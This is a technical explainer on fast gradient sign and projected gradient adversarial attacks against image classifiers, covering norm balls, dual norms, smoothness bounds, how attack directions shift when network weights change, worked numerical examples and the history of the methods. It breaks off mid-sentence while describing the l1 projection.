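# Fast gradient and projected gradient attacks: how attack power, step size and iteration count affect the stability of the attack direction

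## Input gradients, norm balls and what it means for an attack direction to change

A gradient attack makes a neural network err by slightly changing its input. The attacker computes how the network's error responds to each number in the input, then shifts all the numbers at once in a direction that raises the error. On image classifiers, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

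The direction of the shift depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the weights change a little and the attacker repeats the calculation, the direction will be somewhat different. The size of the difference depends on the attack's strength, step size and number of steps, and on how large the network's gradient is and how quickly it varies from one input to the next.

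### The attack problem

Take a classifier $f_w$ with weights $w$. It turns an input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, into one score per possible label, and its prediction is the label with the highest score. A deep network with $d$ layers alternates multiplication by weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation:

$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots).$$

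A loss $\ell(f_w(x),y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing $w$ while the data stay put. An attack raises the loss by changing $x$ while $w$ stays put, and its main tool is the input gradient

$$g_w(x)=\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x),y),$$

a vector with one entry per input number, each entry being the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. Suppose the input has only two numbers and $g=(3,4)$. Adding a small perturbation $\delta$ then raises the loss by roughly $3\delta_1+4\delta_2$. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1, the best one under this approximation points along the gradient itself, $\delta=(0.06,\,0.08)$, and it raises the loss by about 0.5.

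An attacker with no limit on $\delta$ could simply swap the photograph for another one, so the problem needs a budget. Fix a norm and an attack power $\varepsilon$, and solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f_w(x+\delta),y).$$

The permitted perturbations form a norm ball. This ball is round under the Euclidean norm and a cube under the maximum norm, which lets every coordinate move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the rest. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore allows much larger perturbations under the maximum norm. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels, a perturbation at a corner of the cube with $\varepsilon=0.1$ has Euclidean length $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, derived bounds on how far gradient attacks move when the weights change. In their experiments with Euclidean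 attacks, they set $\varepsilon$ to 5 per cent of the average length of an input, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

At each step, adversarial training attacks the current network on a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem, in which the attack is the inner maximisation and the choice of weights is the outer minimisation.

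### Why attackers settle for gradients

For a deep network, the loss is generally not concave in $\delta$. It can have many separate local maxima inside the ball, and reaching one does not rule out a higher one elsewhere.

This difficulty is provable in the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) includes a proof that finding the largest loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the activation that returns $\max(0,z)$. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether any input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ receives a different label is NP-complete. Their proof builds a ReLU network that computes a given logical formula, so that attacking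 the network is equivalent to satisfying the formula.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the hardness result to the common smooth activations, for which even approximating the worst-case output to within some fixed error is NP-hard in networks six units wide. Slightly perturbing the weights at random does not remove the hardness in general. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that with independent random noise on every weight, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, given a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks and leaves open how hard typical trained ones are.

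NP-hardness rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still described the question as open on 28 November 2026.

Exact tools exist and are useful on some networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between programs that either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. Each task had a time limit, and the rules gave 100 tasks at 3.6 minutes each as an example of a permissible benchmark. That is tolerable for checking a finished network but too slow for training one. Forty passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images involve two million attacks, which at 3.6 minutes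 each would take nearly fourteen years on one machine.

An input gradient, by contrast, takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. Attackers therefore either replace the loss with its linear approximation and take one step, or take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. These attacks often work well. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with exact answers on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The best result from the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled input by only 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average. It is hard to know whether that accuracy carries over to large networks, because exact answers are not available for them.

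### Replacing $w$ by $w+u$

Now compute an attack $\delta_w(x)$ on the network with weights $w$. Replace $w$ by $w+u$, where $u$ is small, and recompute the attack on the same input with the same settings. How large can

$$\|\delta_{w+u}(x)-\delta_w(x)\|_2$$

be? This is the quantity that Farnia and colleagues bounded. Their "small" is fairly generous: in a network of $d$ layers, each weight matrix may change by up to $1/d$ of its own size, so a tenth per layer in a ten-layer network.

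Two perturbations in the same Euclidean ball each have length at most $\varepsilon$, so by the triangle inequality they differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, however different the two networks are. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=2.44$, this limit is 4.88. A bound on how far the perturbation moves is informative only when it is below this limit, which is easy to forget when the bound is a long product of matrix norms.

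Euclidean distance is the natural measure for proofs. For direction alone, the usual choice is cosine similarity,

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\delta_w^{\top}\delta_{w+u}}{\|\delta_w\|_2\,\|\delta_{w+u}\|_2},$$

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If both perturbations have length exactly $\varepsilon$, the two measures carry the same information, because the squared distance equals $2\varepsilon^2(1-\cos\theta)$. An angle of 10 degrees then corresponds to a distance of $0.17\varepsilon$, 60 degrees to $\varepsilon$, and 90 degrees to $1.41\varepsilon$. If the lengths differ, the measures come apart: halving a perturbation leaves its cosine with the original at 1 but moves it by half its length.

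The cosine between two attacks should also be compared with the cosine between two random directions. In 784 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their cosine has a standard deviation of $1/28$, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 between two attacks is therefore far above chance, even though the angle between them is 73 degrees and the distance is $1.18\varepsilon$ if both have length $\varepsilon$.

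### Direction, loss and success

The attack direction can reverse even when the loss it reaches stays the same. Suppose the input is a single number, the loss after a perturbation $\delta$ is $\delta^2+w\delta$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The best perturbation is $+0.1$ for $w=0.001$ and $-0.1$ for $w=-0.001$, and the loss is 0.0101 in both cases. A change of 0.002 in the weight therefore moves the best perturbation by the full $2\varepsilon$. An attack that follows the gradient also reverses, because the gradient at the starting point $\delta=0$ is $w$, which is so close to zero that a tiny shift changes its sign.

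Real networks also have many peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient attacks from 100,000 random starting points in the maximum-norm ball around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90 degrees. Only the starting points varied in this experiment, while the weights stayed fixed. Anyone comparing attacks on two networks should therefore start both from the same point, because the random start alone could account for most of the difference.

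If the loss can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, then moving $\delta$ by a distance $t$ changes the loss on a given network by at most $Kt$. A stable direction therefore limits how much lower the loss can be when an attacker uses the old perturbation instead of the new one. Even when the direction is unstable, the old perturbation may still produce as high a loss as the new one.

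An untargeted attack succeeds if the perturbed input stays within the budget and receives a different label, so success is binary even though the loss varies continuously. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the loss is below 0.69, that probability exceeds one half and the attack has failed. In a ten-class problem, a loss above 2.30 means the probability is below one tenth, so another label must have a higher probability. Between those values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the input is misclassified. An input just short of the boundary between two labels can cross it after a tiny change in $\delta$, while an input far beyond the boundary can stay misclassified after a large change.

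People who prove guarantees for adversarial training often compare a trained network with slightly altered copies of itself, each of which has its own attack, so they need to know the distance between the attacks. People who reuse old perturbations to save computation during training mostly need those perturbations to keep the loss high after the weights change. Testers who try attacks made on one network against another need to know whether the attacks succeed. Two separately trained networks may differ by far more than a small $u$, so the theory of small weight changes only partly helps these testers.

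### The constants that limit the movement

The Lipschitz constant of a function $h$ is the smallest number $K$ such that $\|h(a)-h(b)\|\le K\|a-b\|$ for all inputs $a$ and $b$. The function $3x_1+4x_2$ has Lipschitz constant 5 in the Euclidean norm, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5.

The smoothness constant $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient. For $x_1^2+3x_2^2$ the gradient is $(2x_1,\,6x_2)$, so $L=6$, and moving the input by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.6. The linear function $3x_1+4x_2$ has $L=0$ because its gradient is the same everywhere. ReLU networks generally have no finite $L$ because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the input gradient can jump with it. Farnia and colleagues therefore assumed smooth activations such as tanh or ELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU.

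The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1 sends $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ to zero. Its spectral norm is 2, although no entry exceeds 1.

Spectral norms matter because they give cheap upper limits on the other two constants. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1 in size, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. For the smoothness of the loss, Farnia and colleagues used

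$$L\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2,$$

where the activation and the loss each have slopes, and rates of change of slope, of at most 1. Three layers of spectral norm 1 give $L\le 3$. Three layers of spectral norm 2 give $L\le 8\times(2+4+8)=112$. The true value may be much smaller, since the formula allows for every layer stretching the same signal as much as it can. Sharper figures are expensive. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to other norms, including the maximum norm.

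For its direction to be stable, the gradient must stay away from zero as well as vary slowly. The one-number example showed that a limit on how fast it varies is not enough, since $L$ was only 2 there. The gradient floor $\kappa$ is an assumed lower limit on the gradient's length throughout the ball, and the ratio $s=\varepsilon L/\kappa$ compares the two effects. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $L=20$ and $\kappa=4$, then $s=0.5$. The gradient anywhere in the Euclidean ball then differs from the gradient at the centre by at most half the length of the centre gradient, so the angle between them is at most 30 degrees. For the gradient at another point to be the exact reverse of the one at the centre, it would have to change by at least $2\kappa$, because both gradients have length at least $\kappa$. The change is at most $\varepsilon L=s\kappa$, so a reversal is impossible whenever $s$ is below 2.

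All of that concerns one network. The new weights affect the attack direction through the gradient shift $D$, and multi-step attacks also have a step size $\alpha$ and an iteration count $r$.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Attack power | Largest norm the perturbation may have |
| $\alpha$ | Step size | Length of each step in a multi-step attack |
| $r$ | Iteration count | Number of steps |
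| $L$ | Smoothness constant | Most the input gradient can change per unit of distance in the input |
| $\kappa$ | Gradient floor | Assumed lower bound on the Euclidean norm of the input gradient throughout the ball |
| $D$ | Gradient shift | Largest change in the input gradient, at any fixed input in the ball, when $w$ becomes $w+u$ |
| $s=\varepsilon L/\kappa$ | Gradient variation ratio | Most the gradient can change over a distance $\varepsilon$, relative to its smallest size |

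## Single-step attacks under the Euclidean, maximum and other norms

The cheapest gradient attack computes the input gradient once, at the unperturbed input, and then takes one step as large as the budget allows. Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, with the weights and label fixed. Close to $x$,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta .$$

The fast gradient method (FGM) swaps the loss for this linear approximation and maximises it exactly:

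$$\delta^{\mathrm{FGM}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ g^{\top}\delta .$$

Farnia and colleagues define FGM this way for any norm. Doubling $\delta$ doubles $g^{\top}\delta$, so if $g$ is not zero, the best perturbation uses the whole budget. Its direction depends on the shape of the norm ball.

### The gain is ε times a dual norm

The largest value of $g^{\top}v$ over all vectors $v$ of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of $g$, written $\|g\|_*$. Scaling $v$ by $\varepsilon$ scales this maximum by $\varepsilon$, so FGM raises the linearised loss by exactly $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. The increase in the actual loss differs from this by a remainder, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) includes a short proof that the remainder shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$.

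Under the Euclidean norm, $g^{\top}\delta=\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The maximum is at $\theta=0$, so

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\|g\|_2 .$$

The maximum norm limits each entry of $\delta$ separately. The attacker can therefore treat $g^{\top}\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ one term at a time, and the best choice for each entry is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, whichever matches the sign of $g_i$:

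$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It ignores how large each gradient entry is and keeps only the sign.

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so here $\varepsilon$ limits the total change. Each unit of change to entry $i$ can raise the loss by $|g_i|$. The attacker should therefore put the whole change into the entry where $|g_i|$ is largest, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$.

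All three are cases of the $\ell_p$ norm, $\|\delta\|_p=(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives the condition $|g_i|=\lambda|\delta_i|^{p-1}$ for every entry, so $|\delta_i|$ is proportional to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. Define $q$ by $1/p+1/q=1$. The exponent $1/(p-1)$ then equals $q-1$, and fixing the length gives

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\|g\|_q .$$

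At $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and the perturbation points along the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the non-zero entries approach the same size. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the largest entry dominates the rest.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the general formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves it from Hölder's inequality, $g^{\top}\delta\le\|g\|_q\|\delta\|_p$. The $\ell_1$ case in Lyu and colleagues is missing the sign, and the lemma in the 2019 paper mistakenly has the $p$-norm in the denominator, where its proof correctly has the $q$-norm.

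Here are four of these perturbations for the gradient $g=(3,\,4,\,-12)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$:

| Norm limiting $\delta$ | Perturbation | Linear gain | Euclidean length | Cosine with $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | (0, 0, −0.1) | 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.92 |
| Euclidean | (0.023, 0.031, −0.092) | 1.30 | 0.100 | 1 |
| $\ell_3$ | (0.046, 0.053, −0.091) | 1.44 | 0.115 | 0.97 |
| Maximum | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.90 | 0.173 | 0.84 |

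The maximum-norm attack gains the most only because its ball is the largest. If the sign perturbation were scaled down to a Euclidean length of 0.1, it would gain 1.10, less than any other perturbation in the table at that length.

The maximiser is not always unique. If two gradient entries tie for the largest size, an $\ell_1$ attacker can split the budget between them in any proportion. Under the maximum norm, where a gradient entry is zero, the matching entry of the perturbation can take any value in $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ without affecting the linearised loss. The usual convention $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$ sets it to zero. If the whole gradient is zero, every allowed perturbation gives the same linearised loss, and the Euclidean formula divides by zero.

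### Lengths and angles in many dimensions

If no gradient entry is zero, FGSM moves the input to a corner of the cube, at a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a common maximum-norm budget for it is $8/255$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. For an ImageNet photograph of about 150,000 numbers, the same budget gives a distance of about 12.

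For $p\ge 2$, a perturbation with $\ell_p$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon d^{1/2-1/p}$, as Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) note in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. On CIFAR-10, this limit is about $7\varepsilon$ for $p=4$ and $43\varepsilon$ for $p=32$, compared with $55\varepsilon$ for the maximum norm.

Length aside, the sign perturbation also points somewhere other than the gradient. Because $g^{\top}\mathrm{sign}(g)=\|g\|_1$ and $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ has length $\sqrt d$,

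$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The cosine is 1 when all entries have the same size and falls towards $1/\sqrt d$ when one entry is much larger than the others. At a given Euclidean length, a sign perturbation achieves a fraction of the best possible linear gain equal to this cosine.

If the gradient's entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and their root-mean-square value is $\sigma$. In high dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector therefore approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, an angle of 37 degrees. Anderson and Berg (2017) obtained this limit in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, which studies how well weight vectors keep their direction when a network stores only their signs. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found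 angles close to 37 degrees, and slightly larger ones in the higher layers. These measurements were of weights, and input gradients need not look Gaussian. If the gradient's entries instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the cosine would be 0.71 and the angle 45 degrees.

Mehouachi and Jabari interpret $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$ as the number of entries that matter. If 100 of 784 entries are equally large and the others are tiny but not zero, this number is about 100. The cosine of the angle between the sign perturbation and the gradient is then $\sqrt{100/784}=0.36$, which corresponds to 69 degrees. The angle is this large because most of the perturbation's length comes from pixels that barely affect the loss. They also proved that the angle between the Euclidean and $\ell_p$ perturbations never shrinks as $p$ rises from 2. In the three-entry example, this angle grows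 from 0 at $p=2$ to 15 degrees at $p=3$ and 32 degrees at the maximum norm.

### Where the two main versions came from

Szegedy and colleagues found the first adversarial examples for deep networks by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for a small perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. This was slower than a single-step attack. At the time, many people suspected that extreme non-linearity made networks vulnerable.

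*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are built from nearly linear parts, which make training easier. In a single linear unit with output $w^{\top}x$, where $w$ has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the output by $\varepsilon mn$. This increase grows with $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 784 weights all of magnitude 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the output rises by 7.84. Random changes of $\pm0.1$ to every pixel would typically move it by only 0.28, because most of them cancel. The paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to exploit this weakness.

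Their error rates belong to the history of the subject, since they come from undefended networks of 2014:

| Network and data | $\varepsilon$ | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without the attack) |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

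The MNIST maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white. That is a large change for a photograph, but people can still read the digits. On one ImageNet photograph, the network GoogLeNet changed its answer at $\varepsilon=0.007$, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

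The success of FGSM is some evidence for the linear explanation, but later results have challenged it. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact calculation of where those regions begin and end along a line. The original images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This rules out exact linearity over the step. A rough linear approximation could still hold, because a network can cross many region boundaries while its gradient changes little, and FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient to be mostly right.

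The Euclidean version came into use soon afterwards, mainly to make networks more accurate on ordinary data. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) trained MNIST networks with both kinds of perturbation. The test error on unperturbed digits was 0.788 per cent with the maximum norm and 0.708 per cent with the Euclidean norm, against 1.11 per cent for plain training. These figures are also historical, and they measure ordinary accuracy, not the strength of either attack. The team tried attack powers $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.1 for the maximum norm and from 1 to 3 for the Euclidean norm. Multiplying the first range by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives Euclidean lengths of 1.4 to 2.8, so the two searches covered similar perturbation sizes.

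Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied the Euclidean step to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so they perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents words. Their formula is $-\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, with a minus sign because their $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which the attacker wants to lower. As a control, they replaced the attack with random noise of a set size, and every version of adversarial training beat every version with noise. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) later presented the Euclidean and sign formulas as two approximations to the same problem in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) had already done so in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, with the $\ell_1$ attack as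 a third case.

Names and formulas for these attacks vary. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues called the Euclidean version "Fast Gradient L2". *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, gives an FGSM formula that omits the sign function and adds $\varepsilon g$. This perturbation has the same direction as the Euclidean FGM's, but its length is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so it depends on the size of the gradient as well as on $\varepsilon$.

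### How far the linear approximation can miss

The smoothness constant $L$ limits the error. Walk from $x$ to $x+\delta$ in a straight line. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient has changed by at most $Lt\|\delta\|_2$. Adding up the effect of that change along the path gives

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^{\top}\delta\big|\le\int_0^1 Lt\|\delta\|_2^2\,dt=\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\le\frac{L\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

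for any perturbation in the Euclidean ball. The FGM step therefore gains at least $\varepsilon\|g\|_2-L\varepsilon^2/2$, while no perturbation in the ball can gain more than $\varepsilon\|g\|_2+L\varepsilon^2/2$. Subtracting one from the other, FGM falls short of the best possible loss by at most $L\varepsilon^2$. As a share of the linear gain, that is $\varepsilon L/\|g\|_2$, which is never more than the ratio $s$.

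With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $L=20$ and a gradient of length 4, the linear gain is 0.4 and the error is at most 0.1. FGM therefore gains between 0.3 and 0.5, and no perturbation in the ball gains more than 0.5. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the linear gain but quarters the error bound.

The guarantee is much weaker for FGSM because its perturbations can have Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which raises the error bound to $Ld\varepsilon^2/2$. This bound is $d$ times as large as for Euclidean FGM at the same $\varepsilon$, but the linear gain is at most $\sqrt d$ times as large.

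If the loss is linear in the input, then $L=0$ and one step finds the true maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one step is also exact for logistic regression, even though its loss is curved. That loss depends on the input only through the number $w^{\top}x$ and always rises in the same direction, so the linear approximation gives the best perturbation even though it misestimates the gain.

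Curvature can harm an attack in two ways. The first is that the step can be too long. Suppose the input is one number and the loss after a perturbation $\delta$ is $\delta-5\delta^2$. The gradient at zero is 1, so FGM moves to $+\varepsilon$. The loss peaks at $\delta=0.1$, where the gain is 0.05. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the step passes the peak and the gain is zero. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ the attack lowers the loss by 0.15. A weaker attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would do better than either. Here $L=10$ and the error of the linear approximation is exactly $L\varepsilon^2/2$, so the general bound cannot be tighter. The bound also guarantees that Euclidean FGM raises the loss whenever $\varepsilon<2\|g\|_2/L$, and $s<2$ is enough for that.

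Overshoot may explain an observation in the 2018 survey that a sixteenfold increase in FGSM's power hardly changes the classifier's error rate. Kurakin and colleagues found an error rate of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

A step of the right length can also point in the wrong direction. Let the loss be $\delta_1+20\delta_2^2$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The gradient at the centre is $(1,0)$, so the FGM step raises the loss by 0.1. The best perturbations in the ball are about $(0.025,\,\pm0.097)$. They raise the loss by 0.21 and point 76 degrees away from the FGM step, because the gradient at the centre does not reflect the steep rise along the second coordinate.

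This second loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so it never falls below its linear approximation. FGM cannot overshoot there, but it can miss the best point on the boundary. Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks on single-step attacks and plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images, which was roughly convex after ten passes through the data. If that is typical, a wrong direction is a more common problem than overshooting in such networks. Multi-step attacks address it by recomputing the gradient along the way.

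Training also affects the size of the error. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* reports how far a network's internal features depart from their linear approximation as the perturbation grows. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to about the attack power used in training, while normally trained networks departed much further.

### Random starts and valid pixels

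A common variant of FGSM begins from a random point in the cube. It draws each entry of a noise vector $\eta$ uniformly from $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, computes the gradient at $x+\eta$, takes the sign step from there, and cuts each entry of the total back to the range $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g(x+\eta))\big).$$

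Wong and colleagues proposed this to prevent a failure in which a network trained on single-step attacks learns to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks.

The random start also makes the perturbation smaller. If an entry has a positive gradient and positive noise, the step carries it past $\varepsilon$ and clipping returns it to $\varepsilon$. If the noise is negative, the entry ends between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The average size is therefore $0.75\varepsilon$, and the Euclidean length is about $0.82\varepsilon\sqrt d$. When the loss is linear, the random start reduces the attack's expected gain by a quarter and has no offsetting benefit.

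If two runs use the same network and gradient signs but independent noise, their perturbations have a cosine similarity of about $0.75^2/(2/3)=0.84$, so the noise alone puts them about 32 degrees apart.

The perturbed input must also be a valid image, so implementations usually clip it to $x'=\max(\min(x+\delta,1),0)$ when pixel values range from 0 to 1. *Case Study* (2017), on networks that detect diabetic eye disease, gives the same rule with 255 in place of 1. A black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping removes any change that would darken it. This is common on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. If clipping removes half of the 784 entries, an FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon=0.1$ has Euclidean length 2.0 instead of 2.8.

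Under the maximum norm, the clipped perturbation is still the best one for the linearised loss because each pixel has its own limits, but under the Euclidean norm it generally is not. In the earlier example with $g=(3,4,-12)$, if the third pixel is already at zero, clipping the Euclidean step leaves $(0.023,\,0.031,\,0)$, with a linear gain of 0.19. An attacker who accounted for the pixel limits from the start would choose $(0.06,\,0.08,\,0)$ and gain 0.5.

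## Multi-step attacks: step size, projection and iteration count

The projected gradient method (PGM) replaces FGM's single long step with several shorter ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

### The update

The attacker chooses a norm, an attack power $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and an iteration count $r$. The starting perturbation $\delta^0$ is either zero or a random point in the norm ball. The attacker then repeats four operations $r$ times:

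1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbed input, $g^i=\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x+\delta^i),y)$.
2. Find the steepest unit direction for the chosen norm, $\nu^i=\arg\max_{\|v\|\le 1}v^{\top}g^i$.
3. Move by $\alpha$ in that direction, to $\delta^i+\alpha\nu^i$.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.

In one line, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection in the last operation,

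$$\delta^{i+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^i+\alpha\,\nu^i\big).$$

Farnia and colleagues define their multi-step attack this way for any norm. The direction $\nu^i$ is the FGM perturbation for a budget of 1, so it is $g^i/\|g^i\|_2$ under the Euclidean norm and $\mathrm{sign}(g^i)$ under the maximum norm. Each step requires one gradient, so the whole attack takes about $r$ times as much computation as FGM.

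Kurakin and colleagues introduced the maximum-norm version as the "basic iterative method". *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements it as maximum-norm PGD without a random start.

### Three steps by hand

In the earlier example with loss $\delta_1+20\delta_2^2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGM raised the loss by 0.1, although the best perturbations in the Euclidean ball raise it by 0.2125. PGM started from zero ends at the same point as FGM. The gradient is $(1,\,40\delta_2)$, which equals $(1,0)$ wherever $\delta_2=0$, so every step runs along the first axis and the attack stops at $(0.1,\,0)$.

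A small offset is enough to change this. Here are three Euclidean steps with $\alpha=0.05$, starting from $(0,\,0.01)$:

| Step | Gradient | Before projection | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0.010) | 0.002 |
| 1 | (1, 0.40) | (0.046, 0.029) | (0.046, 0.029) | 0.063 |
| 2 | (1, 1.14) | (0.079, 0.066) | (0.077, 0.064) | 0.159 |
| 3 | (1, 2.56) | (0.095, 0.111) | (0.065, 0.076) | 0.180 |

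The first step stays inside the ball. The second ends 0.103 from the centre and the third ends 0.146 from it, so the projection shrinks both distances to 0.1. After three steps the perturbation points 49 degrees away from the FGM direction. After eight steps the angle is 71 degrees and the loss is 0.211.

With sign steps and the maximum norm, the attack converges in two steps from the same starting point. Both gradient entries are positive, so the perturbation moves to $(0.05,\,0.06)$ and then to $(0.1,\,0.11)$. The projection cuts this to the corner $(0.1,\,0.1)$, and further steps leave it there.

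### Projections and valid pixels

Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each entry of the perturbation $\delta$ to $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$. Under the Euclidean norm, it multiplies any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves the direction unchanged.

The $\ell_1$ projection is less obvious. If the absolute entries add up to more than $\varepsilon$, it reduces all of them by the same amount $\lambda$ and sets any entry smaller than $\lambda$ to zero:

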